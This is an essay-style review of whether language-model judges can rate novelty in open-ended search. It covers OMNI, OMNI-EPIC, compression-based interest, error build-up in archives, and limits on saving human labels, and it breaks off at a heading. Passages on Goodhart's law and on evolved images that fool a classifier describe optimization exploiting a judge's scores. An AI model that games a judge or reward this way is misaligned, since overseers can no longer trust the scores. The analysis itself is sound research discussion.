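# Can language models judge what is interesting in work unlike their training data?

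## Language models as judges of what is interesting

Open-ended search is an area of artificial intelligence research on programs that have no fixed goal and keep producing new things by building on what they have already made. Researchers take biological evolution and human culture as their models, since both have produced novelties for a very long time without aiming at an end point. An artifact is anything the program makes, such as a task for a robot, an image, a theorem or a research idea. The program discards some artifacts and keeps the others in an archive, which grows as the search runs and supplies the starting points for new artifacts.

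Much therefore depends on what gets into the archive. Researchers used to decide this with a formula, such as one that rewards rarity. In recent years many have instead used a language model as a judge, asking it whether each new artifact is novel, interesting or worthwhile. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) describes this as the usual practice today and argues that as conjectures and ideas become easier to generate, selecting among them becomes the bottleneck. According to Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, systems that generate research ideas also use language models' verdicts on novelty, both to score their output and to filter and refine candidates within the pipeline. The AI Scientist, which develops a machine-written idea into a finished paper, is a well-known example.

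A language model learned what counts as interesting from things people have written, but an open-ended search is meant to reach things people have not written about. If the model's judgments become unreliable as the search proceeds, the search has no way to detect this, because it builds on whatever the model approves.

### Why novelty and learnability are not enough

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, and an observer tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error, or loss, in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

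- Novelty: for a fixed amount of experience t, a less predictable artifact always lies further ahead. For every T > t there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], where E stands for the expected value.
- Learnability: more experience makes any given artifact easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The paper uses the example of a television to show that neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone. A screen of random static is learnable, since an observer gradually works out the distribution of the dots, but after that it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching the set to a different, arbitrary kind of static, the observer keeps seeing something new but learns nothing that helps with the next channel.

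Requiring both novelty and learnability rules out static but does much less to rule out trivial variation. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", gives the example of a household agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly different configurations. Each configuration is new to the agent and learnable, and there is no end to them, so a search that selects only for novelty and learnability can keep producing them indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues deal with such cases through the loss function. They define the interesting parts of an artifact as the parts the observer chooses to predict, so an observer with no interest in the position of forks would find no novelty in the rearrangements. This is consistent, but someone still has to supply an observer with sensible interests.

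*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) surveys the long and rather discouraging history of attempts to write those interests down as a formula. Counting how often the agent has met something works in a small world, but in a large one almost nothing recurs exactly, so the count depends entirely on an earlier decision about which things to treat as the same. Rewarding prediction error draws the agent back to the television static, which is always unpredictable. Rewarding learning progress, meaning improvement on some objective, avoids static, but the improvement is visible only after training, and a search has to choose among candidates before then.

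Zhang and colleagues also objected that optimization exploits differences between a formula and what it is meant to measure. They cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for novelty, for example, can produce masses of trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. As an alternative, they proposed using a language model, which they called a model of interestingness. People constantly write about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on a vast amount of this writing should have absorbed the distinction without anyone having to define it. They compared this to Justice Potter Stewart's remark "I know it when I see it". Using a language model also answers the complaint about timing, since a verdict takes one query and arrives before any training. Zhang and colleagues expected that Goodhart's law would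 still apply, however.

### The OMNI weighting rule

In its basic form, OMNI decides how often an agent should practice each task on a fixed list. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. One test environment was Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. The list there held 15 tasks the researchers counted as interesting, 90 dull numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks too hard for the agent.

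The rule begins with learning progress. At intervals the program tests the agent on every task and corrects the success rate for luck, using the rate that random actions achieve: corrected rate = (measured rate − random rate) / (1 − random rate). It then keeps two running averages of the corrected rate, one of which trails behind the other. A reweighting function stretches differences between low success rates and shrinks differences between high ones:

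f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

Learning progress is the absolute difference between f of the faster average and f of the slower one. If the faster average is 10% and the slower is 5%, f turns them into 0.50 and 0.32, so learning progress is about 0.18. The same five-point gap between 90% and 85% gives only about 0.007. Tasks that the agent is just beginning to manage therefore get the most practice, as do tasks that it is forgetting, because the difference is absolute. The program then standardizes these values across tasks, squashes them to between 0 and 1, and uses the results as sampling weights.

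The judge in the Crafter experiments was GPT-3. The program first places the task with the highest success rate in the interesting set. It then prompts GPT-3 to identify which remaining tasks are boring, given that the agent can already do this one well. It sets those aside, adds the unsorted task with the highest success rate to the interesting set, and repeats the process until every task is sorted. If "collect wood" goes in first, GPT-3 should label "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring, and "place table" may be the next to enter. A task counts as interesting if it is never labeled boring, so GPT-3 only has to recognize redundant tasks rather than pick out exciting ones.

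The Crafter prompt also helped GPT-3 recognize such repeats as uninteresting. It opened with three solved examples, each of which labeled numerical repeats of a mastered task "False", meaning not interesting. GPT-3 therefore didn't have to rely on human text alone to judge that collecting three pieces of wood is dull once one can collect one.

Finally the program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001, leaves the other weights as they are, and divides each by the total so that they sum to 1. Take three tasks with learning-progress weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let the judge find the second one boring:

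| Task | Weight from learning progress | Verdict | Weight after the verdict | Sampling probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | interesting | 0.5 | 0.714 |
| B | 0.3 | boring | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| C | 0.2 | interesting | 0.2 | 0.286 |

The new weights sum to 0.7003, and dividing each weight by that sum gives the last column. The judge's verdict cuts the agent's chance of practicing task B on a given draw from three in ten to about one in 2,300. With a multiplier this small, the agent almost never sees a task the judge has dismissed, so wrongly dismissing a good task does much more harm than wrongly letting a dull one through. The dull task still has to compete on learning progress, and its weight falls once the agent has mastered it. OMNI repeats the sorting at every evaluation, so a bad verdict need not be permanent. Agents trained under the full rule learned more tasks than agents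 guided by learning progress alone.

### The OMNI-EPIC loop

A fixed list of tasks limits how far a search can go. In a further experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose the tasks itself. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to the whole environment. EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code". A language model writes the task, the simulated world and the reward as a Python program for a physics simulator. The learner is a small wheeled robot that can roll, turn and jump.

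The archive starts with a few task descriptions written by hand. Each round of the loop then runs as follows.

1. Retrieve. The program picks a task from the archive at random and looks up its closest relatives, five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed to learn. Closeness here means similarity between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. Propose. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, reads these examples and describes a new task in plain language. Its instructions require the task to be learnable for this robot and also interesting, which they spell out as novel, useful according to humans, or creative or surprising.
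3. Write the code. The same model turns the description into a working environment and gets up to five attempts to repair errors.
4. Compare. The program retrieves the ten archived tasks nearest to the new one. A different model, GPT-4o, reads them beside the new task and its code, gives its reasoning, and answers yes or no to the question whether the new task is interesting. If the answer is no, the program discards the task and returns to the beginning.
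5. Train. A reinforcement-learning agent practices the task, starting from the skills of an agent that mastered a similar one.
6. Check success. A function that the language model wrote along with the environment tests whether the robot did what the task required. After a failure the model may revise the environment and let the agent try again.
7. Store. The task enters the archive, marked as learned or failed.

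In one run, the archive held a task about crossing a rainbow-colored bridge with gaps and another about a bridge with moving segments. The model combined these to propose a bridge with both gaps and moving segments, and the robot learned to cross it by starting from what it had learned on the moving-segments task.

Language models thus judge whether a task is interesting at two points, when it is proposed and again once its code exists. Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for the second check. The model that proposes a task sees only a small part of the archive, so it can repeat a task it wasn't shown, and language models often find it easier to evaluate a proposal than to produce a good one. They compare the check to a researcher searching the literature to see whether someone has already had the same idea.

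In OMNI-EPIC's second check, GPT-4o may answer yes if any one of five descriptions fits the task: novel compared with the old ones, creative or surprising, fun or engaging to watch, not too easy for the robot, or useful according to humans. Because a task can pass just for being entertaining, a yes is weaker evidence of novelty than a reviewer's finding that an idea is original.

More important in the long run, each verdict affects what later verdicts are based on. An accepted task goes into the archive even if the robot fails at it, and can then serve as an example for new proposals and as one of the ten neighbors in later comparisons. A rejected task leaves no trace in the archive, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the generator could in principle keep proposing the same kinds of rejected task, though they think this unlikely. An error in either direction can therefore affect later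 rounds, which is less true of OMNI because it repeatedly sorts a fixed list.

OMNI-EPIC produced a more varied archive with its judge than without it. Faldor and colleagues conjectured that the judge might generalize well beyond human data when it can refer to a growing archive of discoveries, but they left testing this to future research.

### Pointwise and pairwise judging

A language model can judge artifacts pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise judging, the model reads one artifact and gives it a score or a yes or no. Gangloff's judge, for example, reads a theorem and rates how significant working mathematicians would consider it. In pairwise judging, the model reads two artifacts and picks the better one. Sternlicht and colleagues use both forms on research ideas. Their pointwise question is whether an idea is novel enough for a leading AI conference, and their pairwise question is which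 of two ideas from the same research area is more novel.

A model can answer the pairwise question more consistently, since it needs no internal standard of how novel a 7 out of 10 should be. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that language models score, found that the gap between pairwise and pointwise judging was larger than the uncertainty in its pairwise estimates. It attributed the problem to pointwise scoring against a general rubric, not to language-model judging as such. The study was about the quality of responses, so its result may not carry over to novelty. A model comparing two artifacts may also favor one because it comes first or second. Sternlicht and colleagues guard against this by asking six times, three in each order, and taking the majority.

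An open-ended search needs pointwise verdicts rather than comparisons, because it must be able to reject two dull tasks, and a comparison always picks a winner. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC therefore use pointwise verdicts, with older tasks supplied as context. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of open-endedness in populations of language models, also uses them. Its judge scores each new artifact from 0 to 5 against all previous ones. An artifact that repeats existing themes and functions scores 0, and one that takes a direction with no meaningful overlap with anything earlier scores 5.

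These judges assess whether an artifact differs from the others in the archive. Sternlicht and colleagues ask a broader question, whether an idea is new to science. A model can largely answer the first question from the text in its prompt, but the second requires knowledge of science that the prompt does not contain. A judge could therefore be reliable on the first question and poor on the second.

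### Three distances from the training data

"Unlike the training data" can mean several things, and it helps to keep them apart.

An artifact is distant in time if it was made after the judge's training data were collected. Sternlicht and colleagues built their test from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and chose six judges whose training data end before the submission deadline. The judges may have seen some of the papers in training as preprints, but they cannot have seen the reviewers' opinions of the papers' novelty, which the conference released only in November 2025, about two months after the deadline.

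Distance in authorship means that a machine made the work being judged, but the judge was trained or validated on human work. This is normal for judges in automated research. Sternlicht and colleagues point out that developers who validate a novelty judge at all have tended to do so on papers by people, and then apply it to ideas by machines. Their own test therefore includes ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single pass, given only the name of a research area.

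Distance in kind means that the artifact belongs to a type that people have not made or written about. Clear examples are hard to find. The best candidates come from artificial life, the study of lifelike behavior in simulations. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) reports that a search guided by large pretrained models found previously unseen lifeforms in Lenia, a world of smoothly changing cells, and in Boids, a simulation of flocking. Even these are only partly foreign, since researchers knew both simulations well and only the creatures were new. Herrmann and Schmidhuber mean something more remote when they speak of domains that human intuition has not yet charted.

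Work can be far from a judge's training data in one respect and close to it in another. A paper that a person wrote last month may be distant in time but otherwise ordinary. A typical OMNI-EPIC task is distant in authorship, and usually in time as well, but it concerns bridges, balls, boxes and doors, and the generator is encouraged to take inspiration from video games. Faldor and colleagues searched online for the same environments and did not find them, but they could not rule out that similar ones were in the training data. A judge's success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that it can judge unfamiliar kinds of artifacts.

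These three causes of failure would also need different fixes. A judge that fails on recent work may lack information, which a literature search or a newer model could supply. A judge that fails on machine-written work may be responding to features of machine prose, which one could try to remove. Failure on work of a different kind from anything in the training data is harder to fix, because there may be no human opinions about such work for any model to have learned.

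One or more of these distances may make the verdicts unreliable, but a judge might also go wrong on a machine-written idea from this year for other reasons, such as the wording of the prompt or the polish of the prose. Those would mislead it equally on a human paper from ten years ago. Telling these causes apart requires some outside check on the judge, which open-ended search rarely provides. When AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, chose moves that professionals would hardly have considered, the result of the game showed whether they were good. A robot task or a research idea has no such result, or has one only after someone has carried it out.

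## Arguments for and against trusting the judge on unfamiliar material

An open-ended search rarely has an outside check on its judge, so much of the case for trusting the judge rests on argument. Faldor and colleagues only conjectured that their judge could generalize beyond human data. Their conjecture depends on three claims: human taste is general enough to carry over to new material, the archive in the prompt shows the judge what the search already has, and judging is easier than generating.

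### Whether human taste transfers

Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that people can often sense that something has potential before they know where it leads. Children at play pick up skills they will need years later, and scientists explore areas whose benefits nobody foresaw. Since people's taste often works on new things, it may be more general than a memory of what turned out well, and a model trained on human writing may have acquired it.

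It is unclear whether language models have learned to judge interest as people do. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared how interesting people and language models found a set of mathematics problems. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and those of crowdworkers ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, which is fairly good agreement. But the spread of the models' ratings often differed from that of the human ratings, and only Mistral 7B Instruct came close to matching it.

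There may also be no single human taste for a model to learn. Because researchers differ in what they think is worth pursuing, *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) models shared standards separately from individual preferences. A judge that learned from everybody's writing may have learned a blend of tastes that no one person has. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) respond to this worry with Hume's view that taste can have a shared standard if competent critics agree. They say that citations record this kind of agreement in science.

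Tong and colleagues also supply some of the better evidence for transfer. They trained language models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations, using 720,341 pairs of papers published through 2024. They then tested the models on 904 pairs from 2025, checking that the answer stayed the same when they swapped the order of the papers. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2025 pairs from 71.7% to 83.1%, about the same as its accuracy on papers from the training period. An older model of similar size, Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 81.5% on the training period to 73.9% on 2025. But its untrained version also did worse on the 2025 pairs, so most of the gain from training remained. They report that the learned judgment also carried over to fields not seen in training.

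This is real transfer, but only to similar papers. The test papers were at most a year newer than the training papers and came from the ordinary research literature. The result therefore bears on whether a model can judge newer work, but hardly on whether it can judge unfamiliar kinds of work or work by unfamiliar kinds of authors. Papers on fashionable topics also attract more citations, so a model can predict citations partly by knowing what researchers are working on. That knowledge would be of little use in a domain with no researchers.

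### What the archive can tell the judge

The archive makes up for some of what the judge doesn't know. GPT-4o, the judge in OMNI-EPIC, needs to read only the ten nearest archived tasks to decide whether the search already has a task like the one proposed. In principle this works however strange the tasks become, provided that the judge can follow the descriptions and the program retrieves the right ten. Retrieval may fail because the embedding model that measures closeness was also trained on existing text, and it may group unfamiliar tasks by their vocabulary even when they differ in substance.

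Comparing a task with the archive can show that it differs from its neighbors, but gives little help in deciding whether it is worth having, because the archive contains only the starting tasks and those the judge itself approved. The judge's past approvals are not independent evidence that those approvals were sound. The only outside information in OMNI-EPIC's archive is a record of whether the robot learned each task, which concerns difficulty rather than interest.

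Hughes and colleagues similarly conclude that a foundation model trained on a fixed dataset cannot keep surprising an observer who has learned that dataset. They allow that a model might escape this limit by recombining ideas placed in its context, as long as it can use "some external measure of validity". In Go, the rules provide one. A language model that judges another language model's proposals is external only in a weak sense, since both learned from much the same text.

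### Whether judging is easier than generating

Faldor and colleagues justified their second check partly on the grounds that judging work is easier than generating it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that this advantage is larger in creative work, because a generator has to search a vast space for something both good and new, while an evaluator only has to assess a given candidate. The paper adds that, where no exact check exists, selecting with such an evaluator raises the expected quality of the output but does not guarantee that any given item is good.

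*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes two familiar reasons why checking an answer can be easier than producing one. The first is that people and models recognize a name on a list more readily than they recall it. The second is that many problems, such as sudoku, have solutions that are quick to verify but slow to find. Neither reason applies very well to judging whether a new idea is interesting, because nobody has yet established the fact that the judge would have to recognize, and there is no rule for checking the answer. The paper also mentions a more relevant result, that language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. This suggests that models can judge work somewhat better than any they can produce, but it doesn't show how much better.

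Even where correct answers exist, models can be barely better at judging an answer than at producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared these abilities on MMLU-Pro and MATH, two benchmarks of academic questions. Models were much better at picking the right answer from a list than at producing it. But when they had to judge whether a single proposed answer was correct, without a reference answer, they were about as accurate as when they answered the question themselves. A judge in an open-ended search also has one proposal and no reference answer.

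*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for easy verification assumes someone has already supplied the standard. A model that has to write the standard itself is generating as well as judging. When OMNI-EPIC prompts a model to judge whether a task is novel, surprising or useful, the model has to work out what would count as useful to a wheeled robot in a world nobody has built before. The judge must invent more of the standard as the search moves further from familiar cases.

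A judge can also overlook good work. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures the share of questions on which at least one of several attempts is correct, minus the share on which the verifier selects a correct attempt. A large difference means that the generator often produced correct answers that the verifier didn't select. So even if judging is easier than generating on average, the judge may not be good enough to pick out the generator's best work.

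### The objections of Herrmann and Schmidhuber

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI-style judges have worked in practice, but for three reasons they doubt that this success will extend to a search that improves itself without limit.

One argument against trusting a judge trained on human writing is that it in effect estimates what a person would want to learn next. People and machines have different knowledge and learn in different ways, so what teaches a person may not teach a machine. If open-ended search is supposed to produce general intelligence, one also cannot assume that today's language models already have the sense of what is interesting that all general intelligences might eventually share.

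How much this objection matters depends on what the search is for. Someone who wants a robot to acquire skills as fast as possible should care what teaches the robot, but someone who wants discoveries that matter to people has reason to prefer human taste, even if it slows learning. Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the problem, since OMNI measures the agent's learning progress directly and uses the language model only to remove dull tasks.

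Herrmann and Schmidhuber also object that a language model cannot look inward to see what more training would teach it. It can only assess material for itself as it would for anyone else. This objection is strongest against a model that selects its own training data. In OMNI-EPIC, however, the judge and the learner are separate programs, and the judge can read a record of what the learner has achieved. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has mastered handling delicate objects but has never managed to peel an egg. Its success rate shows no progress, but a model that reads the whole record might infer that the agent is nearly ready. Their preliminary tests suggested that language models can make such inferences, which could substitute for introspection, though perhaps not equally well.

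The last objection is the most relevant to work that differs in kind from the training data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber write that it is unclear how well a language model can tell a promising direction from a dead end in domains that human intuition has not explored. They present no test in which a model fails at this, but their point that success on familiar tasks is no evidence either way seems correct.

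### Interest as expected compression progress

Herrmann and Schmidhuber propose a criterion of interestingness that makes no reference to people. They count something as interesting if further effort can be expected to reveal more structure in it. They measure structure by compression, because discovering a pattern in data allows a shorter description of the data.

The formal version treats everything as strings of bits. B is the system's compressed record of its experience, o is a new object, and x = Bo is the two joined into one string. Kʳ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps. As the time limit r increases, Kʳ(x) stays level or drops, and a drop at a given r is a discovery that takes r steps of computation to make. The interest of o is how much further one should expect Kʳ(x) to drop as r increases beyond the computation already done.

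Joining a new object o to the existing record B makes interest depend on what the system already knows. Pure noise adds bits that cannot be compressed away. An object with its own pattern can be compressed, but this may not help compress the rest of the record. The most valuable object is one that helps compress the record, or that the record helps compress. A list of the moon's positions would do this for a system that already holds years of tide tables.

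The main theorem concerns how past drops predict future ones. Suppose the last drop occurred s bits ago, on a scale that measures computation by the complexity of the programs it can run to completion. Under two standard assumptions about which strings are likely to occur, the chance of any further drop is roughly

2⁻ˢ,

apart from a correction that depends on the length of the string. Each further bit of stagnation halves the chance. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter, whereas many practical methods go by how large the latest improvement was.

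The two assumptions give different estimates of expected progress. The length prior treats a string as if it had been typed at random, and the algorithmic prior treats it as the output of a program typed at random. If the description could still shrink by g bits, the algorithmic prior makes a further drop about g − 1 times as likely as the length prior does, and multiplies the expected progress by about g(g − 1)/4. With g = 21, those factors are 20 and 105. A third assumption, the speed prior, also penalizes programs for running a long time, and under it the expected progress is close to zero. How interesting an object is therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about the world.

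Herrmann and Schmidhuber checked the pattern on three very simple kinds of computer. They ran about 120 million programs for 2-tag systems, 34 million for the cellular automaton Rule 110 and 2.3 billion in the minimal programming language Brainfuck, each for up to 100,000 steps. In all three, recent progress predicted more progress, and expected progress fell the longer stagnation lasted. The speed prior gave a higher expectation of further progress here than in the theory.

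The proposal has serious limits as a replacement for a judge. No program can compute the length of the shortest description in every case. The theorem's scale converts to running time through the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. That time soon exceeds what any physical computer could run. The authors acknowledge this and offer their experiments as evidence that the trend holds at realistic scales, but those experiments used toy programs. They also suspect that in rich domains such as biology or the weather, a long history of discoveries should count for more than their theorem allows.

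A more practical difficulty is that an object has no history of compression until the system has spent some effort on it. The rule is therefore better for deciding which projects to continue than for choosing among a thousand untried proposals, as OMNI's judge does with one query. The rule also ignores content, so two objects with the same compression curve are equally interesting whatever they are about. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that knowledge of content is a better prior, since an experienced system learns which families of objects tend to reward further work. But a language model's taste could also be described as a prior, learned from human experience, and it is again unclear whether that prior suits objects unlike any that people have studied.

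### An observer that learns only through its prompt

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in similar terms. They give one definition based on prediction error and another based on compression, and conjecture that the two are equivalent under suitable conditions. The compression version replaces the observer's error with the number of bits the observer needs to describe an artifact. Novelty then requires that there is always a later artifact with a longer description, and learnability requires that more experience always shortens the description of any given future artifact.

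Novelty and learnability both depend on the observer, so the same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could never learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both new and learnable, and an alien who knew vastly more about the subject would understand them at once and find nothing new. A system can also stop being open-ended for the same observer, as when a Go program's style becomes too unusual for an average player to learn from.

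On one view, people are the observers who matter most, and a judge inside the system is a proxy observer whose task is to steer the search toward what people would find novel and learnable. The judge should therefore copy human taste. This is difficult because it must predict people's reactions to things they have not yet seen, including reactions they would have only after learning something new.

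Most judges are frozen, meaning that their weights do not change during the search. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) restates the definition to give the observer an explicit internal state, which it updates from the history of artifacts. A frozen judge has no such state apart from its prompt, so if the prompt holds ten archived tasks, those ten are the only history available to it.

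The learnability condition can then fail even as the archive grows. Suppose the archive goes from 500 tasks to 5,000 but the ten nearest to some new task stay the same. The judge has the same information as before, so it predicts the new task no better. A larger archive will often supply closer neighbors, which does help the judge, but the judge still cannot build up an understanding that depends on hundreds of tasks at once. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar limit in a person reading through Wikipedia, who will struggle with the chain rule after forgetting what a derivative is. Faldor and colleagues expect that future models may fit the whole archive into a prompt. That would solve the storage problem, but the judge would still have to learn from one reading what a researcher learns over years of work.

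An observer that keeps losing its history can also judge the same thing to be novel again and again. Retrieving the most similar tasks from the archive protects against exact repetition, but it works less well when an old idea appears in a different setting, because the new version may not closely resemble anything in the archive.

One advantage of the fixed weights is that the judge's standards cannot loosen as the search goes on. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose its loss function without knowledge of the system, since an observer free to redefine success could find anything open-ended. But fixed standards also cannot change for good reasons, as people's do when a discovery shows them that a neglected subject is important. Zhang and colleagues suggested retraining the judge on new human evaluations as often as necessary, an approach they call open-endedness with human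 feedback. This would keep the judge up to date only as long as people can follow what the search produces.

### How errors enter the archive

Suppose, however, that the judge's ability stays exactly the same on unfamiliar material. The archive can still get worse. Let π be the share of proposed artifacts that are worthwhile, t the rate at which the judge accepts worthwhile ones (a rate here, not a time), and f the rate at which it accepts worthless ones. The share of accepted artifacts that are worthwhile, known as the judge's precision, is

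precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 1,000 proposals, with invented figures.

| Situation | π | t | f | Worthwhile accepted | Worthless accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar material | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Fewer good proposals, same judge | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Fewer good proposals, weaker judge | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 160 | 320 | 33% |

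In the second row the judge is as good as before, and precision falls only because more of the generator's output is bad. This could easily happen as a search moves away from what people have tried, since most departures from a working design are worse than the original. In the third row the judge also gets worse, by an assumed amount. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a reason to expect some change of this kind, noting that language-model judges make both sorts of error and that their reliability can vary across regions of the output space.

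Tasks that the judge wrongly accepts affect later steps. If the ten neighbors that OMNI-EPIC retrieves are a fair sample of the archive, on average one of them is worthless in the first situation and nearly seven are in the third. The judge compares each new task with these neighbors, so it may reject a good task because it resembles a bad one accepted earlier, or accept a worthless task because it differs from the other worthless ones. The generator also takes its examples from this archive.

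The damage can build up over repeated rounds. Suppose, extending the example, that half the proposals based on a worthwhile artifact are worthwhile, but only a tenth of those based on a worthless one. The archive starts out 90% worthwhile, and each round builds only on what the previous round accepted. With the better judge (t = 0.9, f = 0.1), the worthwhile share settles at about 88%. With the weaker judge (t = 0.8, f = 0.4), it drops to 63% after one round and 52% after two, and settles near 43%. OMNI-EPIC draws on its whole archive, including old tasks, so such a decline would take longer.

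The feedback can also help, because once a worthless task is in the archive, the judge has a reason to reject close copies of it. The same mistake may then become less common. Whether the feedback helps or hurts overall depends on whether worthless tasks mostly repeat one another or keep taking new forms. A judge that prefers familiar-sounding text would also reject good tasks because they are strange.

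### How many human labels a judge can save

One remedy is to have people label a small sample of artifacts and use the labels to correct the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much labor this can save. They consider an evaluator who wants to estimate b, the share of a model's answers that are good, when each answer is either good or bad. Human labels are accurate but take a lot of work to collect, while the judge's verdicts take little work but may be biased.

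The correction is simple. Average the judge's verdicts over a large sample, then use the labeled sample to measure how far the judge is off, and subtract the error. If a judge approves 48% of 10,000 artifacts, and on the labeled ones its approval rate is 28 points too high, the corrected estimate is 20%. Dorner and colleagues showed that a weighted version of this method is the best available among unbiased estimators that treat the judge as a black box. Its benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. However many verdicts one collects, the judge can stretch the labels by a factor of at most

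1 / (1 − ρ²),

which means that it can save at most a share ρ² of them.

Their main theorem applies when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save no more than half the labels. If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information. A judge that recognizes 95% of the good answers and 45% of the bad ones also has 90% agreement, and it saves about 18% of the labels.

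Dorner and colleagues found that the limit held in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a binary judge more than doubled the value of the labels only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses, GPT-4 never did so. With the same correction method, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could exceed the limit, multiplying the value of the labels by up to four.

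Only part of this carries over to judging interest. OMNI-EPIC's verdicts are binary, as the theory assumes, and human opinions are similarly expensive. But the factor-of-two limit holds only if the judge's agreement with people is no higher than the share of worthwhile items. In a search, most proposals may be poor, so a judge can often agree with people just by rejecting proposals. Agreement exceeds the worthwhile share in all three situations in the table above (90% against 50%, 90% against 20%, and 64% against 20%), so the main theorem does not apply.

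The more general limit, ρ², still applies. For the same three situations, it is about 64%, 53% and 10%. A judge could therefore replace nearly two-thirds of the human labels on familiar material, but only about one in ten after the decline in the third row, where people would also find the work hardest.

Two other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Dorner and colleagues assume that each item has a true label, but researchers disagree about what is interesting, so it matters whose opinions are used as labels. The theory also concerns the average quality of a batch, but a search has to accept or reject each artifact, and a corrected average does not show which ones are bad.

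The labels must also come from the same population as the artifacts under assessment. Dorner and colleagues stress that a judge's bias can vary widely between evaluated models, so evaluators have to measure it again for each one. The output of an open-ended search changes as the search runs, so human labels from the first thousand artifacts may be a poor guide to the judge's errors on the ten-thousandth. The search would need new labels at every stage.

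## Experiments inside open-ended search systems

Most experiments on judges inside a search run the system with and without the judge, then compare the outputs. This shows whether the judge helps the search, but not necessarily whether its verdicts are right. The comparison also depends heavily on who decides afterward whether the outputs are good.

### Images evolved against a classifier

An experiment that predates language-model judges shows what can happen when a search pursues whatever a trained network rates highly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used simulated evolution to produce images, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier had learned from 1.3 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, such as starfish and baseball. For each class, the program kept the image that had received the classifier's highest confidence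 so far. It then picked a kept image at random, altered it, and used the new version to replace the kept image in any class where the new one received higher confidence.

The experiment used two ways of encoding an image. The first stored each pixel separately, and after 20,000 generations its images had reached 99% confidence for only 45 classes. The second used a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repetitive patterns. Its images reached a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to that for natural photographs. Yet most of the images were unrecognizable to people. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. These images had features that distinguish one class from the others but lacked the overall structure of the object.

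People had already bred recognizable pictures with the same pattern-making network on Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose which images become the parents of the next generation. When Nguyen and colleagues gave some of these pictures to the classifier, its first label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. The classifier's labels matched people's judgments fairly well on pictures that people had selected but poorly on pictures that evolution had selected using the classifier's own scores, so testing it only on human selections would not have revealed the problem.

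Averaging the outputs of three networks with different architectures and retraining on fooling images each helped only in part. Evolution still found images that the averaged networks classified with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Retraining the photograph classifier to recognize fooling images as a separate class cut its median confidence in newly evolved ones from 88% to 12%. But a classifier of handwritten digits was as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining as before.

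The same experiments also produced some images that resembled their class once a viewer knew the label, including a strawberry, a bagel and a digital clock, and the collection was very varied. The researchers entered some images in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. So a judge that is often wrong can still lead a search to things people like, at least if people pick out the good ones afterward. The researchers' companion paper on the "innovation engine" (2015) explored how to combine such networks with evolution for open-ended, creative search.

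The comparison with language-model judges is imperfect. Confidence that a picture shows a starfish doesn't measure whether the picture is interesting. The evolutionary program also rewarded every small gain in confidence over thousands of generations, whereas OMNI's judge only sorts tasks into interesting and boring, which gives a search much less to exploit.

### Tasks learned with OMNI

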